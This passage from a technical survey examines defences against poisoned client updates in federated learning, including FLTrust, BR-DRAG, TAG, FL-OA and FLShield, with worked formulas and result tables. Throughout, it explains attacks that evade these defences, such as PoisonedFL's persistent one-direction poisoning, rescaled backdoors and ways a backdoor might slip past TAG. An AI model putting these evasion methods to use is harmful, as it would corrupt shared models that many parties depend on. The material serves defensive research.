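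| Clothing | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Smartphone movement | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Tissue images | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

No untargeted attack raised FLTrust's error more than 0.04 above FedAvg's error without an attack. FLTrust also stopped a backdoor attack in which malicious clients multiplied their updates by the number of clients. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on every attacked image with FedAvg, on 96% with the median and on 2% with FLTrust. This attack relies on oversized updates, which rescaling removes, so the result doesn't show how FLTrust would handle a backdoor attack that uses updates of normal size.

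The adaptive attack was probably weaker than its name suggests. Its search starts from an existing attack that Fang and colleagues had tailored to the trimmed mean. On each of the six datasets, FLTrust had the same error rate to two decimal places under both attacks, so the search seems to have made the attack almost no stronger in these settings. The search took only 100 random steps for each malicious client, in a space of many thousands of dimensions. It did find much more harmful updates in some other settings, for instance when one class dominated the server's data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

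The rival methods in these experiments had no clean data, so the comparison shows that a trusted reference helps, but not whether FLTrust uses clean data better than Zeno or LFR does.

Raising the share of malicious clients gave mixed limits. On the non-IID digits, FLTrust withstood the existing untargeted attacks with up to 90% of clients malicious, and the backdoor attack with up to 95%. Against the adaptive attack, it stayed close to FedAvg's normal error with just over 60% malicious on the IID digits and up to 60% on clothing and CIFAR-10. The limit was just over 40% on the non-IID digits and tissue images, and 40% on the smartphone data. (In one passage, Cao and colleagues extend the 90% limit to the adaptive attack on the non-IID digits, which conflicts with their own figure of just over 40%.)

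### Which parts of the method matter

Cao and colleagues removed or changed one part of FLTrust at a time and repeated the attacks on the non-IID digits. The table shows the resulting error rates. "Trim attack" is the one tailored to the trimmed mean, and "scaling attack" is the oversized backdoor.

| Version | No attack | Trim attack | Scaling attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
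| Server trains alone | 0.21 | – | – | – |
| Server's update joins the average | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Negative scores kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Only longer updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A server that trained alone on its 100 examples had an error of 0.21. Training with the clients gave a lower error, even when a fifth of them were malicious.

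Clipping at zero matters most, and the example with three clients suggests why. If client 2 keeps its score of −1, the sum of the scores drops from 1.4 to 0.4, and the combined update becomes (5, 0), five times as long as the server's. With a second client like it, the sum would be −0.6 and the update (−5, 0), which moves the model backward. Honest clients with non-IID data can also have negative cosines, which probably explains the high error when there is no attack.

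Rescaling is essential against the backdoor attack that uses oversized updates, but makes little difference otherwise. Cao and colleagues expected enlarging short updates to help, because short updates more often come from honest clients, but it reduced the error by at most 0.01.

Cao and colleagues explain that including the server's update with a trust score of 1 makes the model less accurate because the server's dataset is small and its update takes weight away from honest clients. That fits the slightly higher error without an attack, but it doesn't obviously explain why the adaptive attack made the model useless, since adding a trusted update should dilute the malicious ones.

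### Correcting updates instead of discarding them

*FoggyTrust* (2026) criticizes FLTrust for ignoring an honest client whose update happens to point away from the server's, and notes that FLTrust does not correct for differences between clients' data. Several later methods try to correct for these differences. For example, FLTG clips the cosine at zero, like FLTrust, but then picks one of the clients as a further reference, and FLEST combines FLTrust's score with a second score from clustering the updates.

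Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, propose a larger change called BR-DRAG. The server keeps every update but pulls it toward its own. With r for the server's update, the corrected version of client i's update is

vᵢ = (1 − λᵢ) · (‖r‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ + λᵢ · r, where λᵢ = c · (1 − cᵢ).

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pull, and cᵢ is the cosine as before. The server then takes a plain average of the corrected updates. With c = 0.5, the value used in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the results for the three clients in the example are as follows.

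| Client | Cosine | λ | Corrected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | (0.82, 0.54) |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | (0.68, −0.64) |

The average is about (0.83, −0.03). BR-DRAG has turned client 2's reversed update into a copy of the server's, so the model makes more progress in the first coordinate than with FLTrust. In the second coordinate, client 3's update still cancels client 1's, because BR-DRAG, like FLTrust, compares updates only with the direction of the server's update.

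BR-DRAG fixes the weakness in FLTrust's theorem. At c = 0.5, a corrected update's component in the server's direction is ‖r‖ · (1 + cᵢ²)/2, which is at least half of ‖r‖ whatever the client sends. Malicious clients therefore can't reduce the model's progress in that direction to almost nothing. But the model depends more heavily on the server's data, because when a client's update disagrees strongly with the server's, BR-DRAG largely replaces it with the server's.

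Xiao and colleagues prove convergence for non-convex losses and non-IID client data, again with any share of malicious clients. The average squared gradient falls at the same rate as in Zeno's guarantee, down to a floor. They assume that honest updates are neither extremely long nor extremely short compared with the server's, and that on average they point in its direction. The proof also restricts c according to the share of malicious clients in the round and the average cosine of their updates. A server doesn't know either value, so it can't check that its choice of c meets the conditions.

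In the experiments, the server picked 10 of 40 clients per round and had 3,000 clean examples, thirty times FLTrust's default. With 30% of clients malicious and sending reversed updates, BR-DRAG was 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points more accurate than FLTrust in two tests on CIFAR-10. With 60% malicious, BR-DRAG still trained, while two median-based methods failed. On equal hardware, the server's extra work took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as a client's training.

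The lead over FLTrust is doubtful because Xiao and colleagues used a different formula for FLTrust. The original keeps the direction of the client's update and replaces its length with the server's, but their version keeps the length and replaces the direction. In another test, they put FLTrust's trust scores into BR-DRAG, and accuracy fell. But they divided the weighted sum by the number of clients instead of by the sum of the scores. In the example above, this would shrink FLTrust's step from 0.71 to 0.33, so slower training could explain some of the drop.

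### Keeping the updates or the clean data from the server

Like the loss tests, FLTrust doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) splits the comparison between two servers. One holds each client's update with a random mask added, plus an encrypted copy of the mask, and the other holds the decryption key. Together they compute the update's length and its cosine similarity to a reference, without either server seeing the update. This protection presumably fails if the two servers collude.

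*Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) aims for privacy that holds however much computing power an attacker has. Its results on CIFAR-10 were comparable to FLTrust's. The paper also cautions that researchers still don't fully understand defences based on cosine similarity, which have a known weakness to backdoors.

In FL-Auditor, a scheme described in *FL-OA* (2026), a third party holds the clean data and works with the server to audit updates. This helps a server that has no suitable data, but the server then has to trust the auditor. In fine-tuning, the server may already have suitable data. The provider in *Federated Art Chase* had trained its starting model on clean images and kept 1,000 of them for FLTrust.

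### Attacks that persist over many rounds

Later evaluations disagree about how well FLTrust resists attacks. *XFED* (2026), which proposes an attack that needs no collusion, reports that FLTrust can withstand all the leading attacks it considers if no single class is too common in the server's data. Zhang and colleagues warn in their benchmark that defences looking for particular patterns in updates, including cosine similarity, may be less effective when an attacker makes only small changes.

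The most damaging evidence comes from *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024). Fang and Gong also helped design FLTrust. Xie, Fang and Gong argue that the malicious updates in earlier attacks partly cancel out because their direction is chosen anew each round. In a test on digits, more than 40% of the parameters in the malicious updates from an attack by Fang and colleagues changed direction between consecutive rounds later in training. PoisonedFL, the attack Xie, Fang and Gong propose, pushes the model in one random direction throughout training.

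PoisonedFL needs no knowledge of the defence or of honest clients' data. The attacker only has to add fake clients, which receive the global model as all clients do. The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and the server selected a tenth of all clients each round. The table shows FLTrust's error rates as percentages. For comparison, it includes the most harmful of seven other attacks, five of which had access to every honest client's update.

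| Dataset | No attack | Worst of seven other attacks | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3.4 | 12.6 | 88.7 |
| Clothing | 16.7 | 21.3 | 88.4 |
| Purchase records | 21.5 | 65.2 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 88.8 |

Random guessing would give an error of 90% on the three image datasets, so the attack made those models nearly useless. All eight defences in the study, not just FLTrust, failed on CIFAR-10, with error rates of 80% or more, so clean data gave the server no clear advantage here.

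The blind spot in the two-parameter example is a likely explanation. A random direction is almost at right angles to the server's update, so a malicious update will often have a small positive score, and rescaling then gives it the same length as any other. Its effect in one round may be slight, but the server scores each round independently, and a slight push can add up over thousands of rounds if it is always in the same direction. The parts of honest updates at right angles to the server's update tend to cancel out. The 2021 adaptive attack on FLTrust optimised each round separately, so it could not exploit this build-up.

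FLTrust is vulnerable on the purchase records even without PoisonedFL, because the Min-Max attack alone raised its error from 21.5% to 65.2%. This seems to conflict with the favourable finding in *XFED*, which also used purchase data. The two studies may have given the server different clean examples, and *XFED* found FLTrust highly sensitive to their mix of classes.

A server can try to detect the attack by looking for clients whose updates keep pushing the same parameters in the same direction. Xie and colleagues tested this defense against PoisonedFL and found that an attacker who varied a small part of the direction in each round could evade detection and lose little of the attack's effect.

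## How good the server's clean data must be

Researchers usually call the server's dataset "clean", which only means that nobody has poisoned it. The defences described so far also need correct labels, enough examples to expose a harmful update, and examples that resemble the clients' data. Some defences also fail if an attacker knows which examples the server holds. A dataset can meet some of these conditions and not others, and each failure does a different kind of damage.

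### Correct labels

Random labelling mistakes do little harm. Suppose a tenth of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine classes. A model with true accuracy a will then score about 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)/9. If an update lowers the true accuracy by one point, the score falls by 0.89 points. The test is slightly less sensitive, but the better model still scores higher.

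Deliberate mistakes are worse, because they all favour the same wrong answer. FedVal detected clients that had relabelled their pictures of horses as deer, because the server's pictures of horses were labelled correctly. If an insider had relabelled those as deer too, the malicious clients would have had the lowest loss on horses, and the server would have given them extra weight. With 100 pictures split evenly among ten classes, the insider would have to change only ten.

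Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not withstand poisoned server data, which the provider could end up with by collecting examples from the internet or employing someone dishonest. But they argue that 100 examples are few enough for the provider to produce and label itself. For future work, they suggest splitting the data into subsets with different levels of trust.

### Enough examples

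If a model's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n random examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 90% and 100 examples, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. A single measurement therefore cannot distinguish an update that lowers accuracy by one point from sampling error. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes 3,600 examples.

Testing the old and new models on the same examples makes the comparison more precise, because much of the sampling error affects both. If the sample happens to contain many hard pictures, both models do badly, and the difference between them changes little. Only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison.

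Suppose an update makes the model's answer wrong on 2% of all examples and corrects it on another 1%, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. In a paired test, where the old and updated models are tested on the same 100 examples, the measured difference has a standard error of √((0.02 + 0.01 − 0.01²)/100), or about 1.7 points. If each model were tested on a separate sample of 100, the standard error would be about 4.3 points.

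In 100 examples, the update spoils two answers and corrects one on average, a net loss of one point. The standard error of 1.7 points is still larger than that loss, and about four times in ten the update will look harmless or even helpful. For the loss to be twice the standard error, the server needs about 1,200 examples if it tests both models on the same ones, or about 7,500 for each model if it uses separate samples.

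Zeno and LFR already make paired comparisons, and they use the loss, which is more sensitive than accuracy, so they can work with fewer examples than these figures suggest. How many fewer depends on the model and the attack. Scoring each class separately, as FedVal does, requires more examples. With ten examples per class, the standard error of a 90% accuracy is 9.5 percentage points. A random sample of 100 also has a 37% chance of containing no examples of a class that makes up 1% of the data.

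Cao and colleagues varied the size of FLTrust's clean dataset from 50 to 500 examples on the non-IID digits. With 100 examples, the error rates under attack were close to that of plain averaging without an attack, and the backdoor almost never worked. Larger datasets reduced the error only slightly. FLTrust uses the examples to compute a direction rather than to measure a small change in accuracy, which may be why so few were enough. But the experiment covered only handwritten digits, which are easy to classify.

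### A distribution like the clients'

In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues drew the server's examples at random from the clients' pooled data before distributing the rest. To test less representative data, they let one class dominate the server's 100 examples and split the remainder evenly among the other classes. The table shows FLTrust's error rates when a fifth of the clients are malicious, except in the last column, which has no attack. The percentages are the dominant class's share of the server's data.

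| Dataset | Adaptive attack, representative data | Adaptive attack, 40% | Adaptive attack, 60% | Adaptive attack, 80% | No attack, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, IID | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Digits, non-IID | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Clothing | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Smartphone movement | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
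| Tissue images | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

FLTrust still worked reasonably well when 40% of the server's examples came from one class, but it could fail abruptly above that share. On CIFAR-10, the error rose from 0.27 at 40% to 0.68 at 60%, and at 80% the model was no better than guessing.

The failure can also stay hidden until someone attacks. At 80%, FLTrust trained almost normally on five of the six datasets when no client was malicious. A provider that tried the method out without attackers could easily conclude that its data were good enough. (The adaptive attack isn't even always the worst. On the IID digits at 60%, it produced an error of 0.12, but the older attack tailored to Krum produced 0.89.)

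With 80 examples from one class, the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 have about two examples each, so the server's update mostly trains the model on one class. Honest updates that train it on the other classes probably get low trust scores, which gives malicious updates a larger share of the weight.

The number of clean examples from the minority classes may matter more than their share of the dataset. *FL-OA* also tested FLTrust on CIFAR-10, apparently with a clean dataset of 382 examples, 79% of them from one class. Accuracy was 74% without an attack and 34% when half the clients sent random noise. A similar imbalance made training fail in Cao and colleagues' experiment, where the clean dataset had 20 examples from the minority classes instead of about 80. However, the two experiments also used different models and training settings.

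Both experiments changed only the mix of classes, and the server's images still came from the same collection as the clients'. Real server data may differ in other ways, for instance because the images come from another make of scanner. The test of BANT on five hospitals, with a public set of heart recordings on the server, is closer to that situation. BANT did well, but this was one task with very few clients.

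### Secrecy from the attacker

Tests that measure loss are the most vulnerable if the server's examples leak. A neural network can easily memorise 100 examples, so an attacker who has them can train a poisoned model that keeps its loss low on those examples but makes mistakes elsewhere, and can check the result before sending it. Zeno draws its examples after the gradients arrive, but this precaution helps only if the server draws from a large pool. If the pool has only 100 examples, the attacker can prepare for all of them.

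This makes public datasets less attractive. They are convenient, and other people have often checked the labels, but an attacker can download them too and only has to guess which one the server uses.

Keeping the server's data secret matters less for FLTrust. Cao and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker the server's update and every client's cosine similarity, so the error rates above do not depend on secrecy. Secrecy also would not have stopped PoisonedFL, which uses no information about the server's data.

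Even when the server's examples stay secret, an attacker can often approximate them with data from a compromised client, because the server's data should resemble the clients' data. The attacker can use the client's data to check in advance whether an update is likely to pass the server's test. This check becomes more accurate as the server's dataset becomes more representative.

### Backdoors and the limits of clean examples

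A dataset can meet all four conditions and still fail to reveal a backdoor. The server's examples lack the trigger, so a backdoored model answers them correctly. More examples of the same kind don't help, because the server would only measure the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs more precisely. The exception is a trigger that occurs naturally. If one picture in a thousand has the feature, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including such a picture, but a single wrong answer would hardly stand out.

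In *Trusted Aggregation (TAG)*, Lavond, Cheng and Li (2024) look instead for the backdoor's side effects on ordinary inputs. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class before it picks an answer. They observed that training on a backdoor shifts these scores more than honest training does, most of all for the class the attacker wants the model to choose. TAG uses the clean data to estimate how large a shift honest training can cause.

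1. The server trains a copy of the global model on its clean data, as an honest client would.
2. It runs the old global model, its own trained copy and every client's model on the clean data, and records the scores for each class.
3. For each trained model and each class, it measures how far the distribution of scores has moved from that of the old global model, and keeps the largest of these distances.
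4. It multiplies the distance for its own copy by a factor of at least 1 to set a limit, and leaves out every client whose distance is above the limit.

The experiments use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 30% of the pictures have a "bird" score below 2 under the old model and 55% do under a client's model, the distance for birds is at least 0.25. If the largest distance for the server's own copy is 0.15 and the factor is 2, the limit is 0.30, so the server accepts a client whose largest distance is 0.25 and leaves out one whose largest distance is 0.45.

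The factor allows for honest clients whose training changes the model more than the server's did. Lavond and colleagues justify values between 1 and 2 by assuming that an honest model's distance for each class is equally likely to take any value from 0 to some maximum. For the class with the highest maximum, b, the average distance is b/2. The largest distance over all classes therefore averages at least b/2 and never exceeds b, so b is between one and two times that average. They concede that the assumption may be unreasonable. They used 2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred classes) and 1.1 for STL-10, another image dataset. They also smooth the limit over rounds, because a limit based on one round varies enough to let a malicious client through by luck.

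Lavond and colleagues tested TAG with the same malicious clients sending 10%, 20% or 40% of each round's updates from the first round onward. They used the distributed backdoor attack and Neurotoxin, which confines the malicious change to parameters that honest clients rarely alter. TAG blocked both attacks on all three datasets with little loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. The median, the trimmed mean and FLTrust failed at every level, although FLTrust sometimes delayed the backdoor. The researchers explain that a backdoor attacker mostly trains on the ordinary task, so its update points in much the same direction as an honest one.

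That is a better result against backdoors than those in FLTrust's own experiments, since these attacks don't rely on oversized updates. But neither attack was designed to evade TAG. An attacker could add a penalty during training that keeps the scores on ordinary pictures close to the old model's, and could estimate the limit by training an honest copy on its own data. It is an open question whether a backdoor would survive such a penalty.

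The limit can also become useless. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance never exceeds 1, so if the server's own copy moves by 0.5 or more, a limit of twice that distance excludes nobody. This could happen early in training, when the model is changing quickly.

### Whether a server can get such data

Cao and colleagues argue that a small clean dataset is often affordable. Google created one for next-word prediction by asking employees to type on its Gboard keyboard, and a provider that trains a digit classifier can pay people to label some digits.

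Others consider the requirement unrealistic. *XFED* objects that a trusted dataset violates a basic principle of federated learning, that the server must not store any client data. *FL-OA* argues that such a dataset is hard to build because privacy rules prevent the server from taking samples from users' devices. Wang, Chen and colleagues accept that FLTrust and Zeno++ (a later version of Zeno) don't need an honest majority, but point out that these methods can be used only where the server has such a dataset.

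The objection in *XFED* is too broad, because the server stores no client data when employees type their own sentences. The objection does apply to Cao and colleagues' experiments, which took the server's examples from the clients' pool. A real server can't sample that pool, so the balanced columns in their results show the best case.

The better argument against data made by employees is that it may not be representative. A technology company's staff probably don't write like the public, and a server that judges updates using sentences written by staff could penalise clients who use a dialect or slang. The cost also depends on the task. Anyone can label a digit, but labelling tissue images takes a pathologist, and the images have to come from patients. When the clients are hospitals, they may be the only ones with suitable examples.

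Some designers therefore avoid clean data. *GShield* (2025) presents a defence that instead learns what honest updates look like by clustering the clients' updates. Such a defence gives up the independent evidence that validation provides.

### Outside auditors

A server without suitable data could ask another organisation to run the check. FL-Auditor works this way, and *FL-OA* develops the idea further. The server forwards each update to an auditor, which trains its own update on its clean data, computes trust scores much as FLTrust does, and returns the scores with the rescaled updates.

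FL-OA changes two other things. Clients train with extra correction steps that make honest updates more alike. The auditor also compares only the 30% of each update's entries that it considers most important. For an entry with absolute value x, the importance is

x + |x − m| / (m + ε),

where m is the median absolute value of that entry over all clients and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The entries that count are therefore large, or unusually different in size from those of other clients. The aim is to avoid comparing vectors with millions of entries, where honest and malicious updates can look equally far from the reference.

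The clearest test compares FL-OA with the same training method followed by plain averaging. On strongly non-IID CIFAR-10, malicious clients reversed the signs of half the entries in their updates. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Malicious clients | Plain averaging | FL-OA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| 50% | 55.4 | 68.0 |
| 60% | 36.4 | 65.7 |
| 70% | 15.7 | 61.0 |

Comparisons with other defences are harder to interpret because those defences use ordinary local training, and *FL-OA* cautions against reading them as a measure of defensive strength. In a test on CIFAR-100 with half the clients sending noise, removing both of *FL-OA*'s changes to local training lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Auditing all entries instead of 30% lowered it by between one and four points. A good part of *FL-OA*'s advantage therefore does not depend on who holds the clean data.

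The server averages whole updates, including the 70% of entries the auditor didn't compare. An attacker could also hide small changes in those entries and repeat them every round, as PoisonedFL does.

Good auditor data is not enough when the clients' data differ greatly. In one experiment, each client had only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy stayed below 60% even without an attack, and giving the auditor all ten classes did not solve the problem. When 20% of the clients sent noise, accuracy was 53%.

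An auditor also adds delay. Each update in these experiments was 41.8 megabytes, so the server had to forward 836 megabytes to audit 20 clients. With 30 clients, a round took 7.5 minutes, compared with 4.1 for FLTrust.

More importantly, the auditor could collude with malicious clients by raising their scores or lowering those of honest clients. *FL-OA* suggests averaging the scores of several independent auditors, but one dishonest auditor can still shift the average considerably. If four auditors give a malicious update 0.05 and a dishonest fifth gives it 1, the average is 0.24, almost five times the honest score, whereas the median is still 0.05.

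An auditor also needs a source of data, and it is subject to the same privacy rules as the server. A hospital regulator or a testing company might hold suitable records, but in the experiments the auditor received another slice of the same dataset as the clients. Clients also lose some privacy, because two organisations now see their individual updates, and either could try to reconstruct training data from them.

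### Synthetic data

The server can also generate the examples it lacks. *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models* (2024) describes several defences that do this. One from 2020 uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce realistic examples while another learns to tell them from real ones. The server reconstructs training data from the clients' updates, tests each client on this data, and removes clients below a fixed accuracy. A method from 2023 uses a conditional variational autoencoder, which can generate examples of a requested class, to defend against reversed updates and swapped labels.

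The GAN defence works only to the extent that updates leak private data. If the server can reconstruct pictures good enough to test a model on, it has recovered much of what federated learning was meant to hide. Secure aggregation would prevent this reconstruction.

If clients train the generator that produces the server's validation data, they can poison it. *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) studies clients that jointly train a GAN to produce medical images, where some clients use poisoned data to plant a backdoor in the shared generator. A server that validated updates on such a generator's images would be relying on the clients it was trying to check. Correct labels wouldn't help, because the images themselves could carry the attacker's pattern.

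*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a small clean dataset that the server collects itself and enlarges it with synthetic examples. It defends against attackers who damage both accuracy and fairness between groups, for instance by changing "female" to "male" in their training data. The server trains a reference model on the enlarged dataset and gives each client a trust score that combines its distance from that model with its fairness on the clean data. It accepts only updates whose score is above a threshold. Li and colleagues report that this protected accuracy and fairness better than existing defences, including combinations of robust and fairness-focused methods.

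A small dataset is even more of a problem when the server measures fairness. Suppose the server compares a model's loan approval rates for women and men, using 50 examples of each, and both rates are near 50%. The difference between the two rates has a standard error of ten percentage points.

Synthetic examples can nominally reduce this figure, but they cannot add information about the clients that the original examples lack. A generator trained on 100 records will reproduce any quirk of that sample, such as too few older women with high incomes, however many examples it produces. Synthetic data are probably more useful when the generator has learned from a large outside source, though their distribution may then differ from that of the clients' data.

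### Replacing examples over time

A server that uses the same 100 examples throughout training repeats the same sampling error every round, so a harmful change that happens to look good on those examples will look good every time. If the server draws fresh examples each round, the errors are largely independent and tend to cancel out. This probably helps explain how Zeno could work with four examples per round, since it drew new ones each time from a large dataset.

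Replacing the examples also limits the damage if they leak, and it keeps the data current. People keep typing new names and slang on phone keyboards, for example, and a server with last year's sentences might wrongly flag them as poisoning.

Replacing all of the server's examples every round is rarely practical. FLTrust's digit classifiers trained for 2,000 rounds, so 100 new examples per round would mean labelling 200,000, more than three times the size of the digit training set. Replacing ten examples every 100 rounds would take only 200, but errors would persist for many rounds. Each replacement also gives an attacker another chance to plant bad examples, especially if the server collects its examples from the internet.

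## Using other clients' data for validation

Clients in a federated system already hold the examples that a server struggles to collect. Their data also stay up to date. *SLVR* (2025) points out that a public validation set, by contrast, is hard to keep useful as clients' data change and new clients join.

An attacker also doesn't know which clients will validate its update or what data they hold. It can test a poisoned update on its own examples before sending it, but those examples are a good substitute for the validators' data only if the clients' data are IID. Non-IID data cause a lot of trouble for rules that compare updates, but they make validation by other clients harder to prepare for.

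*Dancing in the Dark* (2018) describes an early design in which the server occasionally interrupts training for a validation round. The server sends the current model to all active clients, waits for their responses, and rejects clients whose updates work against the learning objective. In later designs, clients run the tests themselves. These designs differ mainly in what the server sends to the validators, which can be single updates or small averages, blends of similar updates, or the finished global model.

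### Single updates and small random groups

In *FedReview* (2024), the server randomly picks some clients as reviewers each round. The reviewers evaluate updates on their own training data, rank them, and estimate how many are bad. The server combines the rankings by majority vote and leaves out the suspicious updates. This resembles Zeno's ranking, except that the server needs no data of its own.

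In *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019) start from the same idea but consider it too demanding for every validator to download and test every update. Their server instead averages a few updates into a "sub-model", which clients test.

1. The server shuffles the K updates, splits them into d groups of equal size, and builds a sub-model from the average of each group.
2. It sends each sub-model to e clients picked at random from the same round. No client receives a sub-model that contains its own update, and no client receives more than a fixed number of sub-models.
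3. Each validator runs the sub-model on its own examples and reports, for each class, whether the model classifies that class correctly.
4. The server counts the validators who report a problem, and lowers the group's weight accordingly.
5. It averages the reweighted groups to get the new global model.

In the paper's example, 50 clients send updates, the server splits them into ten groups of five, and three validators test each group's sub-model. That takes 30 downloads, or 110 megabytes per round for a small image model. Validators answer only yes or no for each class because a malicious client could otherwise claim a huge number of correct answers for a poisoned update.

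If r of the e validators report a problem, the server multiplies the group's contribution by

c = max(0, v − 4v(r − 1)² / (e − 2)²),

where v is the weight after a single report. Zhao and colleagues set v to 0.5. With ten validators per sub-model, one, two, three and four reports give weights of 0.5, 0.47, 0.38 and 0.22, and five reports remove the group. A single report may be an honest mistake, so it never removes a group by itself. With three validators, one report halves the group's weight and two remove it. (The formula only makes sense from one report upward. With three validators and no reports it would give zero, so the server presumably leaves an unreported group at full weight.)

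When data is non-IID, a random validator may have no examples of the classes it needs to test. Each client tells the server in advance which classes it has enough examples of, for instance more than 100 pictures of cars. The server assigns the test for each class to clients that qualify, and a client that qualifies for several classes can test them all with one download. The server makes only as many sub-models as there are clients with enough examples of the rarest class. If only four of the 50 clients have enough pictures of cats, the server makes four sub-models, each built from 12 or 13 updates, which makes any one poisoned update harder to notice.

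Zhao and colleagues assume that every class appears in several clients' data. Their method can't help a hospital that is the only one to see a certain disease, since no other client has the data to test its update on that disease. The advance lists also reveal to the server which classes each client holds, which may itself be sensitive information for a hospital.

Small groups make oversized backdoor updates easier to detect. Suppose an attacker multiplies its update by 50 so that it keeps its full effect when averaged over 50 clients. In a group of five, the same update is ten times too large, so the sub-model does badly even on ordinary pictures. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a scaling factor of 10, combining one poisoned update with one to nine honest ones. The sub-model did well on both ordinary and backdoor examples only when the group had ten members. An attacker could scale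 its update by five to match the group, but then it would have only a tenth of the intended effect on the global model.

They also tested how large the penalty must be when one of ten sub-models contains a successful backdoor. A weight of 0.75 left the backdoor working, a weight of 0.5 cut its success rate to about 15%, and two reports cut it to 10%. Halving the weight probably works so well because this attack needs an update exactly large enough to replace the global model. One report would only halve the influence of colluding clients that send poisoned updates of ordinary size in every round.

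The evidence for the method as a whole is thin, because Zhao and colleagues tested its parts separately and don't report how often the complete system caught a poisoned update or penalised an honest one. They compare it with Krum and two other defences only in a checklist of features. They also left out backdoors triggered by an added pattern of pixels, arguing that an attacker can't alter an honest client's images after training.

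### Blends of similar updates

A malicious validator that receives a single client's update can try to reconstruct that client's training data from it (gradient inversion). *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) therefore sends validators "representative models", each of which blends several updates. Unlike Zhao's random groups, which mix honest and malicious updates, each blend combines updates that resemble one another. Most malicious updates therefore end up blended with other malicious ones, and those blends perform visibly badly.

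One version of FLShield makes a blend for every client. If G is the current global model and ω the client's update, the blend is

E = G + (1 − τ) · ω + τ · Σᵤ aᵤ · u / Σᵤ aᵤ, where aᵤ = max(0, cos(ω, u)) / ‖u‖.

The sums run over all the other updates u, and cos(ω, u) is the cosine similarity from FLTrust. Updates that point away from ω therefore contribute nothing. The constant τ is the share that comes from other clients, and Kabir and colleagues set it to 0.75.

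Suppose a client sends (1, 0) and the other updates are the three from the FLTrust example, (0.8, 0.6), (−10, 0) and (3, −4). The client's own update makes up 25% of the blend. The update (0.8, 0.6) makes up about 65%, because it has a cosine of 0.8 and a length of 1. The reversed update, (−10, 0), gets no weight, and (3, −4) makes up about 10%, because its length of 5 reduces its weight.

The second version sorts the updates into clusters and averages each cluster. It needs fewer tests, so Kabir and colleagues recommend it for large systems and the first version for small ones.

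1. It sends the current global model and the blends to validators picked at random.
2. For each class of which it has at least ten examples, a validator computes how much lower the average loss is with the blend than with the current model. It uses at most 30 examples per class.
3. The server estimates the missing entries from the other reports and throws out reports that look like outliers.
4. For each blend, it averages the remaining reports class by class, and takes the result for the worst class as the blend's score.
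5. It keeps the half of the blends with the highest scores.
6. It returns to the original updates behind those blends, limits their length, and averages them.

Ranking blends by their worst class exposes attacks on a single class. Suppose blend P lowers the loss by 0.03 on nine classes but raises it by 0.05 on the tenth, while blend Q lowers it by 0.01 on all ten. P has the better average (0.022 against 0.010), but FLShield ranks Q first because P's worst class scores −0.05. When Kabir and colleagues used the average instead, the share of cars that the final model recognised fell from 84% to 73% under an attack on the car class.

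The last step also matters, because even honest clients' blends contain parts of malicious updates. In a test with a distributed backdoor, malicious updates made up only 8.6% of the accepted blends, but averaging those blends still let the backdoor succeed 51% of the time. Averaging the original updates instead reduced the success rate to 0.4%.

### How well FLShield works

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, 40% of the clients relabelled their pictures of cars as trucks. The table gives percentages for the final model. The first row shows an ideal defence that removes every malicious update and nothing else. RFA is a robust aggregation rule that uses no clean data.

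| Method | Cars labelled as trucks | Cars recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal defence | 4.5 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Plain averaging | 42.1 | 50.7 | 76.2 |
| FLTrust | 35.3 | 57.2 | 73.8 |
| RFA | 7.8 | 52.8 | 79.4 |
| FLShield, clusters | 5.3 | 81.1 | 79.0 |
| FLShield, one blend per client | 6.1 | 83.6 | 78.7 |

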